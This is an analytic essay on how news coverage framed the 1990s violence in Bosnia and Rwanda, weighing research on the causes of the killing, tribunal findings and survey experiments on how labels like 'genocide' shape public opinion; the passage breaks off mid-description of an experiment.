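Only two foreign journalists were in Rwanda when the president's plane came down, and for most of April there were no more than about fifteen. Anne Chaon, who was editing Rwanda stories at Agence France-Presse in Paris, later wrote that "most journalists are not experts in genocide". Many arrived knowing little about the country and were tempted to see the killing as a return of the civil war and of earlier massacres. Chaon blames cautious editors and competing news, such as Bosnia and the South African election, more than the reporters in the field.

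Mark Doyle of the BBC, who stayed for most of the genocide, has reprinted some of his scripts to show that he was describing government-backed massacres by the second week. Del Toro found that the scripts almost always begin with the battle for Kigali and mention the massacres briefly in the middle, and that one says tens of thousands of people have died "in clashes". Both readings are fair, because the scripts included the facts but in an order that made the dead sound like casualties of the battle.

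Journalists who covered Bosnia tend to remember that they got the story right and others got it wrong. Allan Little was bewildered that the tale of Balkan tribes seemed to be the consensus. Mary Battiata of The Washington Post saw "only one story", a war of aggression against a largely defenceless population, and CNN's Christiane Amanpour saw a clear aggressor and a clear victim. Martin Bell of the BBC called for a "journalism of attachment" that would not be neutral between good and evil. Hammond finds this picture of brave dissenters rather self-flattering, because so many reporters and editorial writers agreed with them. But Little may have been describing what he heard from politicians as well as what he read, and Hammond's count covers newspapers, not broadcasting.

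### Later conflicts

Tribal explanations became less common in American news about Africa between 2000 and 2012, but they did not disappear, and reporting still treated the continent as remote from modern life. When violence followed Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007, CBS told viewers "This is a tribal situation", as the media watchdog FAIR recorded, and newspapers wrote of tribal riots. The incumbent had just taken the oath of office despite widespread accusations of vote-rigging.

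A count of the word "tribal" can miss articles that use other words to present mass killing as ethnic conflict. In 2017 Newsweek described the attacks on the Rohingya minority in Myanmar as genocide, while The Washington Post called the same events "intercommunal violence" in a state prone to ethnic and religious conflict.

### From coverage to policy

In a 1996 speech, Boutros-Ghali said that the media had "enormous influence over the international agenda" through what they chose to highlight or ignore (quoted in a war correspondent's 1998 report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York). Content analysis cannot test this claim, because it measures what newspapers printed, not what anyone believed or decided after reading them.

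Governments also influence newspapers. The British papers in Hammond's study took up "ethnic cleansing" only after the State Department's spokeswoman used the phrase on 14 May 1992. Their use of it would have risen somewhat anyway as the expulsions spread, but the use of "genocide" in coverage of Darfur rose more abruptly. British national papers published 14 articles that mentioned both Darfur and genocide in June 2004 and 53 in July, 36 of them after the US Congress declared a genocide on 22 July. Sometimes officials and the press influenced each other. The UN's experts on war crimes in Bosnia cited mostly news reports when they assigned responsibility for ethnic cleansing.

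A single event can also affect both coverage and policy. After the Sarajevo market shelling of February 1994, television carried sympathetic reports and NATO threatened to bomb. The two would have coincided even if no minister had seen the reports.

If Hammond is right about the British press, leading papers blamed the Serbs from the first month, yet Britain resisted the use of force for most of the war. That counts against Kent's belief that the right description would have changed policy. But blame is only one part of a frame, and Hammond recorded whom an article blamed, not whether it suggested that force could work. Coding the remedy separately, as the Sri Lankan study did, would give a closer measure of how the press covered the choice a government had to make.

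The effect of accurate coverage is hard to judge in Rwanda because the word "genocide" became common in the three papers that Del Toro studied only after the Security Council had withdrawn most of the peacekeepers. Des Forges's article in The Washington Post did appear before the Council voted to withdraw them, but we cannot tell from one article what several weeks of accurate front pages would have done.

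## Research on what caused the violence

However often newspapers blamed ancient hatreds, they misled readers only if something else caused the killing. Since the wars ended, researchers and judges have examined evidence that few reporters or diplomats had at the time, including interviews with killers, maps of radio reception and the records of long criminal trials. On this evidence, all three descriptions are at least partly wrong.

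### The ancient-hatreds thesis at its strongest

Bosnia's three peoples lived in peace from 1945 to 1992, so the violence can't be explained by saying they have always fought. Robert Kaplan's version of the ancient-hatred explanation accounts for this peace. *The Banality of “Ethnic War”* (Mueller, 2000) quotes his argument that communism had kept Balkan history "on hold" for forty-five years and so multiplied the violence that followed. On this view, a strong state can keep old enemies from fighting, but parents still teach their children the hatred, and it breaks out once the state weakens.

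The description of ancient hatred draws on real history. During the Second World War the Ustaša, the Croatian fascists whom Nazi Germany put in power, murdered very large numbers of Serbs. Kalyvas and Sambanis (2005), in *Bosnia's Civil War*, think the memory helps explain why Serbs in Croatia wanted to secede when Croatia left Yugoslavia. They add that part of the calm under Josip Broz Tito, who ruled Yugoslavia until 1980, came from his forceful suppression of ethnic protest. The Africa scholar René Lemarchand recalled for Cultural Survival in June 1994 that a Tutsi-led government in Burundi, Rwanda's neighbour, killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people in 1972, nearly all of them Hutu.

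These memories were only decades old. A Serb who was sixty in 1992 could have seen the Ustaša kill his parents. Memories that recent make hatred a more plausible explanation for the violence, although "ancient" is the wrong word for it.

If inherited hatred was the main cause, violence should be common wherever groups with an old enmity live side by side under a weak state. It should start without much organizing, and most adults in the attacking group should join in or at least approve. It should also be worst where the enmity is oldest.

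### How often neighbouring groups fight

Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, estimated how many pairs of ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa could have fought between 1960 and 1979, and compared that total with the number of times violence broke out. They found fewer than three outbreaks per thousand opportunities. Many of these states had weak police forces, so state power cannot explain most of the peace.

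Fearon and Laitin explain peace between ethnic groups by two informal arrangements. In some places, everyone fears that a quarrel between two people will spread to their whole groups, so they take care to prevent it. In others, each group punishes its own troublemakers, and the victim's group leaves the punishment to them because it expects the same in return.

The figure depends on what counts as a chance to fight. Most neighbouring groups have no massacre in their past, and including them makes violence look rare. A defender of the ancient-hatred thesis can say that it concerns only the few pairs with a past massacre, such as Hutu and Tutsi. But the figure rules out the argument, which much of the talk about tribes amounted to, that two peoples were bound to fight because they were different and lived side by side.

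Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied what predicts civil war. They identified 127 civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. A conflict counted as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people, with at least 100 dead on each side.

| Feature of the country | Estimated effect on the risk that a civil war starts |
|---|---|
| $1,000 less income per person | 41 percent higher odds each year |
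| First two years of independence | Odds about five times as high |
| Upheaval in the system of government in the previous three years | 67 percent higher odds |
| About half of the land mountainous, compared with none | 13.2 percent chance over a decade, compared with 6.5 percent |
| More ethnic diversity | No clear effect once income is taken into account |
| An ethnic majority alongside a minority of at least 8 percent | No clear effect |

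In April 1992 Bosnia was a new, very mountainous state whose federation had just collapsed, so by this account it was dangerous regardless of any hatred. Such models are crude, though. When Kalyvas and Sambanis applied a similar model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler to Bosnia, it gave a 5 percent chance of war in the early 1990s, slightly below the average for all countries.

The 2003 study also measures diversity, not hatred. A country made up of two groups that hate each other can have a low diversity score, and Rwanda was roughly such a country. Fearon and Laitin accept that ethnic antagonism often motivates rebels, but they argue that it is too common to predict which countries will have a war, and that a small number of angry people can start one. They use their rule about deaths on both sides to exclude massacres of people who have no organized force. The study can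 therefore help explain why the RPF was able to fight a war in Rwanda, but it explains much less about why the government turned on Tutsi families.

### Who did the killing in Bosnia

The Yugoslav army had so much trouble finding soldiers for the war in Croatia in 1991 that it nearly collapsed, which suggests that most Serbs were not eager to fight their neighbours. Mueller reports that only half of Serbia's reservists, and 15 percent of those in Belgrade, obeyed the call-up, and that whole units mutinied or deserted. In *The Myth of Ethnic War* (2004), the political scientist V. P. Gagnon gives similar figures and points out that Serbian television had spent months showing mutilated bodies and warning of a new Croatian genocide. In a poll across Yugoslavia in 1990, 61 percent of respondents rejected outright the idea that every nation should have its own state.

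The draft figures are better evidence than the poll, because a Serb living in Croatia had good reason to want Yugoslavia kept whole whatever he thought of Croats. The figures show that hatred was not strong enough to give the army the men it needed. They don't prove that the men who refused felt no hatred, since a young man in Belgrade may have dodged the draft because he did not want to die.

According to Mueller, politicians made up for a shortage of willing fighters by recruiting criminals, football hooligans and released prisoners, who could keep what they looted. A UN commission counted 83 paramilitary groups in Croatia and Bosnia, 56 of them Serb. In Višegrad, a town on the Drina, Milan Lukić and about fifteen armed companions terrorized some 14,500 Muslims into leaving. In the sequence Mueller describes, such a band takes over a town, and people of the other group flee to places their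 own gunmen control, where some join up to take revenge. Over time moderates on every side emigrate, so a visitor who arrives late in the war meets mostly fanatics, profiteers and the bereaved, and may easily conclude that the place was always like that.

This account explains Višegrad better than it explains Srebrenica. Mueller concedes in a footnote that what appears to have been the regular army carried out the massacre there, in a calculated and orderly way. The 83 groups had between 36,000 and 66,000 members, which is a large number of people to describe as thugs. Lukić's band could empty a town only because the Yugoslav army had already broken any serious resistance in the region. The CIA paper of December 1994 described almost simultaneous takeovers in towns far apart, which are hard to attribute to bandits acting independently.

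Mueller also thinks that almost any large, disciplined army could have policed the violence fairly easily. The best evidence for this is that the Croatian army overran one Serb-held area in thirty-two hours in May 1995. But by then the Serb side had been losing people and discipline for years, and the Bosnian Serb army still had about 80,000 soldiers in 1994. Mueller has good grounds for thinking that the gunmen of 1992 were weaker than Western governments feared, but the evidence doesn't show that policing them would have been fairly easy.

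### Why leaders would want an ethnic war

Gagnon (1995), in *Ethnic Conflict as an Intra-Group Phenomenon*, argues that the real contest is often among leaders of the same ethnic group. Suppose reformers are about to win a majority and take power from the old party elite. The elite provokes violence against another group, more to silence people than to rouse them. When that group hits back, the threat becomes real, so reform drops off the agenda and anyone who still talks about it looks like a traitor.

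This theory and the ancient-hatreds thesis make different predictions about what happens once the enemy has gone. If hatred of the other group drives the violence, the violence should then subside. *The Myth of Ethnic War* recounts that Serb forces in the Krajina region of Croatia expelled the non-Serbs and then threatened and sometimes killed moderate Serbs for the next four years. Hard-line Croats did much the same to other Croats in the part of Mostar they held.

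Gagnon also cites Vojvodina, a province of Serbia with more than two dozen nationalities, where no sustained violence broke out. That example is less helpful because several theories would predict peace there. As Kalyvas and Sambanis point out, Serbs made up 57 percent of the population and nobody was seriously trying to secede.

One objection to explanations that blame leaders is that they must also explain why people follow. Milošević let Slovenia, the richest republic, secede but fought for Kosovo, the poorest region. Slovenia had hardly any Serbs, so he could not have made a believable case for war there. On this view, leaders can exploit only fears that people already have or can easily acquire. Gagnon replies that leaders don't need to fool anyone. When shells are falling, a villager depends on whoever controls the guns on his side and cannot act on a different opinion. This explains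 obedience during the war well, but it explains less about why people voted for nationalist parties beforehand.

The pattern of violence inside Bosnia is also evidence against hatred as the main cause. Kalyvas and Sambanis coded incidents from UN, State Department and Human Rights Watch records and found that most of the violence occurred in the spring and summer of 1992. It was concentrated in the north, especially the northwest, along the land that connected Serb territories in Bosnia and Croatia. Some other stretches of the front stayed fairly quiet for years. In Hambarine, a village near Prijedor, Serb forces took control on 23 May but did not begin killing and detaining the inhabitants until 20 July.

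Kalyvas and Sambanis interpret the violence as strategic. The Serbs had heavy weapons but too few people to police a hostile population, and they knew their military advantage would shrink. Driving people out quickly took fewer people than guarding them. Kalyvas and Sambanis also find that villages that refused to surrender their weapons or swear loyalty often suffered worse than those that complied.

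The location of the killing does not fully settle what caused it. Northwestern Bosnia had also seen some of the worst massacres of the Second World War, so someone who blamed old hatreds would have expected violence in part of the same area. Investigators also went where they had heard of atrocities, which makes quiet districts hard to study. The timing is stronger evidence against old hatreds, because a fifty-year-old hatred cannot explain why the killing in Hambarine started in the third week of July.

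### Who killed in Rwanda, and why

Ordinary people took part in far greater numbers in Rwanda. Mueller nevertheless argues that about 50,000 hard-core killers, roughly 2 percent of Hutu males over the age of thirteen, would have been enough to kill more than 700,000 people in a hundred days if each killed one person a week. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that 50,000 people could have done the killing.

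In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 men in Rwanda's prisons who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus estimates that there were 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators. Mueller had allowed for as many as 200,000, which he put at under 9 percent of Hutu males over thirteen. Straus divides by the number of Hutu men of working age and gets 14 to 17 percent. Most Hutu men did not kill on either estimate, but Straus's figure of one working-age man in six or seven is too high for the genocide to have been the work of a gang.

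Most of the prisoners were farmers and fathers with no record of violence. They said they had joined mainly because other Hutu pressured them and might punish anyone who refused, and because they were afraid and angry after the president's death and the RPF's advance. Few mentioned a long-standing hatred of Tutsi. Most said they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours, and many had Tutsi relatives.

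Prisoners have an obvious motive to say that someone made them kill, and after eight years they may believe it themselves. But the timing of the killing in Butare supports part of their account, because it suggests that popular hatred alone was not enough. The prefecture had a large Tutsi population, and its prefect, himself a Tutsi, kept it mostly calm for nearly two weeks. Large-scale killing began there after the interim government dismissed him.

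In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much the radio station RTLM contributed to the violence in Rwanda. Whether a village could hear the station depended partly on whether a hill stood between it and the transmitter. The hills had nothing to do with how villagers felt about Tutsi, so the broadcasts probably caused any difference in participation between villages with good and bad reception. Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in each village, and attributed about 10 percent of it, or some 51,000 people, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages that could not hear RTLM but were close to others that could.

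Ten percent of participation is a large share for one radio station, but other causes must account for the remaining 90 percent. This finding is closer than it sounds to Straus's earlier argument that RTLM mattered only at the margins, since reception was poor in many areas and officials and militiamen recruited people face to face.

They disagree more about the number of killers. If 51,000 people are 10 percent of the total, the courts prosecuted about half a million, more than twice Straus's estimate. Some of the accused had assaulted people without killing anyone, and some accusations were surely false. But participation may well have been higher than Straus thought, which would make it even harder to blame the violence on a few thugs. A higher count would not show that the participants acted from ancient hatred, because it would also include people who joined under orders or to get a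 neighbour's cow.

### Fear, resentment and identities that harden

The better arguments that such violence is intractable do not depend on ancient hatred. In 1993 the political scientist Barry Posen applied the security dilemma, an idea from the study of rival states, to ethnic groups. When a government collapses, nobody can rely on the police. If one village buys rifles to protect itself, the next village cannot tell whether they are for defence, so it arms as well. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a fight. The danger is worst where the groups live mixed together, because small pockets of people are hard to defend.

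Parts of the security dilemma argument fit Bosnia. By late 1991, the only café in Višegrad where Serb and Muslim men still sat together was a hotel bar where, Kalyvas and Sambanis say, people went to buy illegal guns. But the dilemma cannot explain why Serb forces, after they had won and disarmed the inhabitants of a town, expelled or killed them even though the threat was over.

*Containing Fear*, by Lake and Rothchild, likewise treats fear of the future as a more common cause of ethnic war than old enmity. In Rwanda such fear had a recent source. In October 1993 Tutsi soldiers in Burundi murdered the country's first Hutu president, and some 200,000 Hutu fled to Rwanda. Lemarchand wrote for Cultural Survival that Rwandan Hutu drew a simple lesson from this: "Never trust the Tutsi." Extremists then had only to tell people that their Tutsi neighbors were the RPF's advance guard. Unarmed families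 posed no danger, so extremists had to teach people to fear them, but people learned readily because part of the fear was reasonable.

Roger Petersen, another political scientist, stresses resentment. In *Understanding Ethnic Violence* (2002), a study of twentieth-century Eastern Europe, he argues that people turn on a group when a political upheaval puts it above them and they feel it does not belong there. Serbs who had belonged to Yugoslavia's largest nation became a minority in Croatia and Bosnia almost overnight. Hutu politicians had told their followers for decades that the Tutsi were foreign overlords who wanted to return. Such resentment can be sincere and widespread even when it is only a year or two old, so its strength is not evidence that it is long-standing.

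In a 1996 article, *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, Chaim Kaufmann argued that it hardly matters how the killing starts, because once people have been killed for their ethnicity, nobody can safely ignore it. Mueller quotes Kaufmann's remark that a person's identity is often imposed by the other side's "most murderous members". For example, the men at a roadblock would treat someone as a Muslim even if he had always called himself a Yugoslav. Kaufmann expected that appeals to a shared country would then fail and that mixed settlements would keep the security dilemma going. He concluded that the fighting will stop for good only when the groups live in separate areas that each can defend.

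Considerable evidence from Bosnia supports this argument. Kalyvas and Sambanis find that some polarization came before the war but that the war greatly increased it, mainly through revenge. Refugees from Serb-held towns formed one of the Bosnian army's most feared brigades, and some of the Muslims who attacked Serb villages around Srebrenica had watched their relatives die. But the polarization seems to have been incomplete. Soldiers on opposite sides of the front swapped cigarettes, chatted over the radio about people they both knew, and sometimes agreed not to shoot.

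Kaufmann's proposal to separate the populations is more doubtful than his account of hardened identities. Separation means expelling people, which the perpetrators were already doing, and Sambanis found in another study in 2000 that partition did little to keep wars from starting again. Accepting Kaufmann's account is also a poor reason not to send troops, because he wanted outside armies to help separate and protect the groups.

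Kaufmann's argument also implies that the ancient-hatreds description was least accurate when governments first used it. In April 1992 most Bosnians had not yet lost anyone to their neighbours. By 1995 many had, and officials who said then that the three peoples could not live together were describing hostility that three years of war had largely produced.

### What the tribunals found about plans and intent

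The description of the violence as organized killing needs equally strict tests. Many who use it also believe that leaders planned the violence long in advance and meant to destroy a people. Two UN tribunals spent more than twenty years on these questions. A criminal court may convict only if the evidence rules out every other reasonable explanation, so an acquittal leaves open whether there was a plan.

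In 2016 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Radovan Karadžić, the political leader of the Bosnian Serbs, of genocide at Srebrenica. It also found that from 1991 onwards he and other Serb leaders had shared a plan to remove Muslims and Croats permanently from land that those leaders claimed. But it acquitted him of genocide in seven other municipalities where Serb forces had committed some of the worst crimes of 1992. The judges were not satisfied that the purpose there was to destroy these groups as well as to drive them out.

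The tribunal reached the same result a year later for General Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army, finding organized persecution across much of Bosnia and genocide in one place. A majority of the judges thought some perpetrators in several other municipalities did intend to destroy the Muslims who lived there, but held that these communities were too small a part of the Bosnian Muslim people to meet the legal definition of genocide.

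The trials also supplied the conclusive evidence about Belgrade's role that the CIA had admitted lacking in 1994. Milošević died in 2006 before the judges reached a verdict, but in 2023 appeal judges found that Jovica Stanišić, the former head of Serbia's State Security Service, had taken part in the plan to remove non-Serbs. His service trained and financed some of the paramilitary units, so an explanation of the violence has to include both the thugs and the planners.

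In 2006 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges ruled that the genocide of the Tutsi was so well established that prosecutors no longer had to prove it. Jean Kambanda, the prime minister of the interim government, had already pleaded guilty to genocide and to conspiring to commit it. It is much less certain when the plan began. Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, whom many writers call the architect of the genocide, stood trial with three other officers. In December 2008 the tribunal convicted him of genocide but acquitted all four of conspiring to commit it before 6 April 1994.

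The judges accepted that officials had drawn up lists of suspects and armed and trained civilians. They thought this was consistent with a plan for genocide, but also with preparing for a renewed war against the RPF or a struggle for power. Mueller states as fact that extremists had planned the genocide for years, which the judges' finding seriously undermines. Lemarchand reasoned in June 1994 that killing which began so soon after the crash must have been prepared. The lists and trained militias do show preparation for murder, but not that anyone had already decided to exterminate the whole Tutsi population.

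Straus thinks the decision came late. In his account, hard-liners who had lost their president and were losing the war escalated within days from murdering opponents to exterminating Tutsi. This fits the judgment and the order of the killings in April, which began with political opponents. The killing was still organized, and the government could arrange it quickly because it already had an army, militias, a radio station and an official on every hill.

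### What is left of each description

Scholars have discredited tribal tension as an explanation for the violence in Rwanda, as Berry writes in *Violence and the Transformation of Ethno-Racial Categories in Rwanda*, and research on Bosnia gives almost as little support to the Balkan version. Old hatred does not explain when the violence began, or why it stopped and started with the decisions of armies and officials. But politicians did not invent the quarrel. Many of the people involved had real memories of massacre and well-founded fears, and leaders could not have brought about the violence without these.

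This research supports the civil-war description more than its critics usually allow. The wars caused the fear that the prisoners Straus interviewed described, and they created the military reasons for clearing northern Bosnia. The description's moral judgment is wrong, though, because nothing in this research suggests that a war between two armies makes the civilians on one side share the guilt of those who murder them.

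Organized killing is the best supported of the three descriptions, provided it means that leaders directed the killing, not that they had planned it years before. The difference would have mattered to a government weighing intervention, because leaders who are still deciding how far to go are more likely to respond to a threat or the arrival of troops than leaders who settled on extermination long ago. The tribunal's evidence does not establish which kind of leader the Security Council faced in the second week of April 1994.

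## Experiments on how descriptions change opinion

The descriptions of Bosnia and Rwanda could help keep governments from intervening only if they changed what somebody wanted done. Survey experiments can test whether such descriptions change opinion. Researchers write two or more versions of a news story, randomly assign participants to read one, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, which researchers call a framing effect. Comparing readers of different newspapers would not show that the wording caused the difference, because people who chose to read The Guardian in 1992 already differed from people who chose the Daily Mail.

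### Adding the word "genocide"

People have argued more about the word "genocide" than about any other description of mass killing. In OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino and his co-author Ethan Weinberg recall that supporters and critics of calling the killing in Darfur genocide both assumed the label would sway the American public, though almost nobody had checked whether it would.

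In an experiment in October 2009, 300 Americans read an invented Associated Press story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the story, rebels from an ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, and the government had responded with a crackdown on civilians it suspected of helping them. The Red Cross estimated that the government had killed 20,000 civilians in three months and warned that hundreds of thousands more could die. In one version, a State Department spokesman and the UN Secretary-General called this genocide. In the other, the spokesman described killing by the government "targeted against civilian populations", and the Secretary-General spoke of "the intentional killing of civilians".

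When the story used the word "genocide," 41 percent of readers said the violence should "definitely" be called genocide, compared with 26 percent when it did not. Readers of the genocide version were only slightly more willing to intervene, to call the perpetrators evil and to see the victims as innocent. None of these differences exceeded 0.3 points on a six-point scale, and all of them could be due to chance. A version that compared the killing with the Holocaust was no more effective.

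Both main versions told readers that a government was deliberately killing civilians, so the experiment tested the effect of the word "genocide", not the organized-killing frame. The word also had little room to change opinion, because most readers thought the violence was genocide without seeing it. Counting those who answered "probably", 77 percent of readers who never saw the word thought so, compared with 80 percent of those who did.

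The sample was also small, at 300 people. It gave the researchers a 94 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point, so they can be fairly confident that the word had no large effect. But the differences they found averaged about 0.23 points, and a sample of this size can easily miss an effect that small.

This result casts doubt on Gregory Kent's belief that the word "genocide" in the news could have greatly influenced policy, at least if that influence was supposed to come through public opinion. Once a report makes clear who is killing whom, the word seems to have little further effect on opinion. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to the same deaths if the story called them tribal warfare.

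Part of the explanation may be that most people don't use "genocide" as lawyers do. In a survey for an institute concerned with Israel's public diplomacy, Mansdorf (2026) found that Americans applied the word to many wars, including some of their own country's, and seemed to associate it with large numbers of dead civilians more than with an intent to destroy a group. Mansdorf has an interest in showing that people use the word too freely, but Valentino and Weinberg found something similar. More than 70 percent of their subjects would call it genocide if a government tried to kill large numbers of innocent civilians from one racial group to defeat a rebellion. People who use the word this way learn little more from it once they have read that 20,000 civilians are dead.

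### Labels when the facts are unclear

A label can matter more when people could reasonably see the act in different ways, which is more likely with nonviolent protest than with 20,000 deaths. *Is terrorism necessarily violent*, an experiment in Israel, found that calling an adversary's nonviolent actions terrorism particularly swayed people in the political centre.

What the victims are called may also affect opinion. In a January 2024 poll of 1,000 Americans, *Genocide* (2024), YouGov asked half of them whether the treatment of "Palestinians in the Gaza Strip" was genocide, and 40 percent said yes. When the other half were asked about "Arabs in the Gaza Strip", 32 percent said yes. With only about 500 people in each half, that gap is barely larger than chance could produce. In the same poll, 55 percent were not sure whether Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya was genocide. Most Americans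 probably viewed Bosnia and Rwanda more as they view Myanmar than as they view Gaza, so many had no settled opinion that a misleading description would have had to overcome.

Kent also worried about reports that said "the Serbs" when they meant an army or its leaders. In *The nation or the leader*, Wang sets out to test the effect of this kind of wording by comparing headlines such as "Russia invades Ukraine" and "Putin invades Ukraine". Wang predicts that naming the nation will give readers a worse impression of its people. If that prediction is correct, Kent was right that the usual names can do some harm.

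Legal labels can also backfire. Krebs (2020) reports a 2017 experiment with 2,000 Jewish Israelis in which labels such as "war crimes" made participants significantly less willing to believe information about Palestinian casualties. The participants were hearing an accusation against their own side. Most American and British readers had no such loyalty to the Bosnian Serb army or the Rwandan government, so they would probably have resisted the same words less.

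Americans are divided by party over Gaza, however. According to AP-NORC's *Democrats are increasingly supportive of the Palestinians, while support for Israel declines*, 52 percent of Democrats say Israel has committed genocide, compared with 13 percent of Republicans. A result from an invented story about Congo in 2009 may not hold for a war in which the word "genocide" has come to signal party allegiance. The poll question is also crude. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2025), at Florida State University, points out that polls usually ask whether Israel is committing genocide without asking whether people think Israel intends to harm civilians.

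*The Public Opinion of Genocide*, an experiment listed for a conference in April 2026, describes the same crisis to three groups, using "genocide" for one, "war crimes" for another and "war" for the third. It is closer than the Congo study to the choice editors faced in 1994 because one of its labels is "war", which suggests two armed sides. The conference listing gives the design but no findings.

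### Changing the whole story

In two experiments published in the Journal of Politics in 2006, Adam Berinsky and Donald Kinder gave people news reports about the 1999 crisis in Kosovo, written as a story that either favoured or discouraged American intervention. The stories affected what people remembered, how they organized it in memory, and what they thought the government should do. In *Making Sense of Climate Change*, a later study in the same tradition, slightly more than 2,000 people read either a story or a plain list of information and then sorted the concepts in it, so the researchers could see which ones each person put together.

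The effect on memory could matter a lot in a long war. A reader who has learned to connect Sarajevo with the massacres of the 1940s may also connect the next shelling with them, even if the report does not mention history. The Kosovo experiments did not follow people for months, so this is only a plausible extension of their findings.

Milojevich and Beattie (2018), in *The Pull of Humanitarian Interventionism*, seem to contradict Berinsky and Kinder. They conclude that which account of the war in Ukraine people read was generally not associated with what they wanted the United States to do. They recruited 556 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some read a bland summary of the conflict. Others read an article that argued for military action to protect human rights, for military action to protect Ukraine's sovereignty, against military action on left-wing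 grounds, or against it on right-wing grounds. A last group read one article that presented all four positions. Everyone then chose among four policies. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the two policies involving military action.

| Article read | Military action over human rights | Military action over sovereignty | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland summary | 52.6 | 10.5 | 63.2 |
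| For action over human rights | 67.5 | 15.0 | 82.5 |
| For action over sovereignty | 52.4 | 25.2 | 77.7 |
| Against action, left-wing | 38.8 | 15.3 | 54.1 |
| Against action, right-wing | 40.7 | 12.1 | 52.7 |
| All four positions | 55.1 | 15.7 | 70.8 |

These figures do not fit Milojevich and Beattie's conclusion. Of the people who read an article in favour of military action, 80 percent chose some form of it, compared with 53 percent of those who read an article against it. After allowing for political values, they still found that the human-rights article roughly doubled the odds of choosing the human-rights option, and the sovereignty article nearly tripled the odds of choosing the sovereignty option. Their conclusion rests mainly on two other results. The two articles against military action did not significantly increase support for the policies they recommended, and the human-rights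 option was popular in every group.

Milojevich and Beattie attribute that popularity to years of news in favour of intervention. But the experiment did not vary how much news people had seen, and the human-rights option was easy to accept because it called for force only if abuses continued. In an earlier article from the same project, they concluded that reports with a single frame do lead readers to adopt it, whatever their values. Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so the percentages would differ in a national sample. This matters less for the differences between groups, because participants were randomly assigned what to read.

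The Ukraine experiment supports Berinsky and Kinder more than it contradicts them. Replacing the whole account moved opinion by tens of percentage points, while adding "genocide" to an account of deliberate killing hardly moved it. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the Ukraine articles presented opposing positions on what America should do, so they changed the recommendation as well as the description. A news report that calls a war an old feud usually leaves readers to decide for themselves what should be done.

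Readers' existing beliefs also limit the effect. In an experiment by the political scientist David Rousseau, strong realists, who think foreign policy should serve the national interest, were much more likely to support military intervention when the news presented it as a matter of security. But frames that conflicted with people's basic outlook had no effect on strong realists or strong idealists. Video had more effect than newspaper text, as long as the pictures matched the words. Television reports on starving prisoners in August 1992 had such pictures, but Rwanda's massacres mostly took place where there were no cameras.

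### When people hear more than one account

Newspaper readers usually encountered more than one description of the war in Bosnia. In *Sectarian Framing in the Syrian Civil War*, Corstange and York tested the effect of hearing competing accounts. In May and June 2015, interviewers visited 2,000 Syrian refugees in Lebanon and told them all that people had explained the war in Syria in different ways. A control group heard nothing more. Other groups each heard that many people described it as one of four conflicts: between Sunnis and Alawis (the religious minority to which President Bashar al-Assad belonged), between democracy and dictatorship, between religion and secularism, or between foreign forces on Syrian soil. The remaining groups heard the sectarian account together with one of the other three. The interviewers then asked how important each of eight possible reasons for the fighting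 was.

Among government supporters, the one-sentence sectarian account on its own raised the importance they gave to sectarian differences by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the least and the most educated of them. The effect vanished when interviewers added the account about secularism or the one about foreign forces, and fell by about a quarter when they added the one about democracy. Opposition supporters, who had long rejected the sectarian account as a slur on their revolution, did not clearly change their answers. The three other accounts changed almost nobody's answers.

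Corstange and York also found that the sectarian account made government supporters rate the whole list of reasons for the fighting as more important, which they interpret as rallying people to the fight. That interpretation goes beyond the question, which asked why people were fighting, not whether they should. The groups were also fairly small, with roughly a hundred government supporters hearing each version. But the effect disappeared in a similar way for other outcomes, including the role of religion in politics, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one question.

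People in the control group ranked sectarian differences near the bottom of the list, whichever side they supported. So someone who describes such a war as an ancient religious feud is not just repeating what the people in it believe.

Rival accounts seem to have had a similar effect in the Ukraine experiment. Of the people who read all four positions, 70.8 percent chose military action, not significantly more than the 63.2 percent of those who read the bland summary. If outsiders respond to rival accounts as these subjects did, the ancient-hatreds frame did less damage in Bosnia, where British editorials blamed Serb forces from the first month, than in Rwanda, where for about a week The New York Times attributed most of the deaths to fighting. But the refugees had lived through their war and had other explanations for it. Americans who could not find Rwanda on a map had fewer, so a single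 account might have influenced them more.

### Believing that something can be done

A person who thinks of a war as an ancient feud will probably also think that outsiders cannot end it. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Jewish Israelis on a related belief, that conflicts never change. In the first, 178 people, many of them students, watched a three-minute video either about the conflict in Northern Ireland and the agreement that ended it, or about travelling in Belfast.

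Across the four experiments, learning about the peace process generally led people to see conflicts as more changeable and their own conflict as less unusual. But it did not make them more hopeful or consistently raise support for concessions to the Palestinians. The effects were often stronger on the left and in the centre than on the right. Telling people at the outset to compare the two conflicts did not help. The method worked better when nobody mentioned Israel and viewers drew the comparison themselves.

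This is some evidence against the claim that descriptions do harm, because people's beliefs changed without much change in the policies they supported. Shulman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which persuading people that conflicts can change did increase support for compromise, so the evidence is mixed. All of these people were parties to the conflict, and a failed concession could endanger their own families, so they had reason to be cautious even when they believed that peace was possible. An American deciding whether to support air strikes in Bosnia faced much less personal risk, and might have acted more readily on the belief that force could work.

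One experiment varied the chance that outside intervention would succeed. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 Americans about an invented country, Esor, whose government threatened to ethnically cleanse a minority called the Braam. Each person compared five pairs of plans for an American intervention. The plans varied randomly in their likelihood of success, in how many Braam and how many other civilians would probably die, and in how many of the Braam wanted to be rescued.

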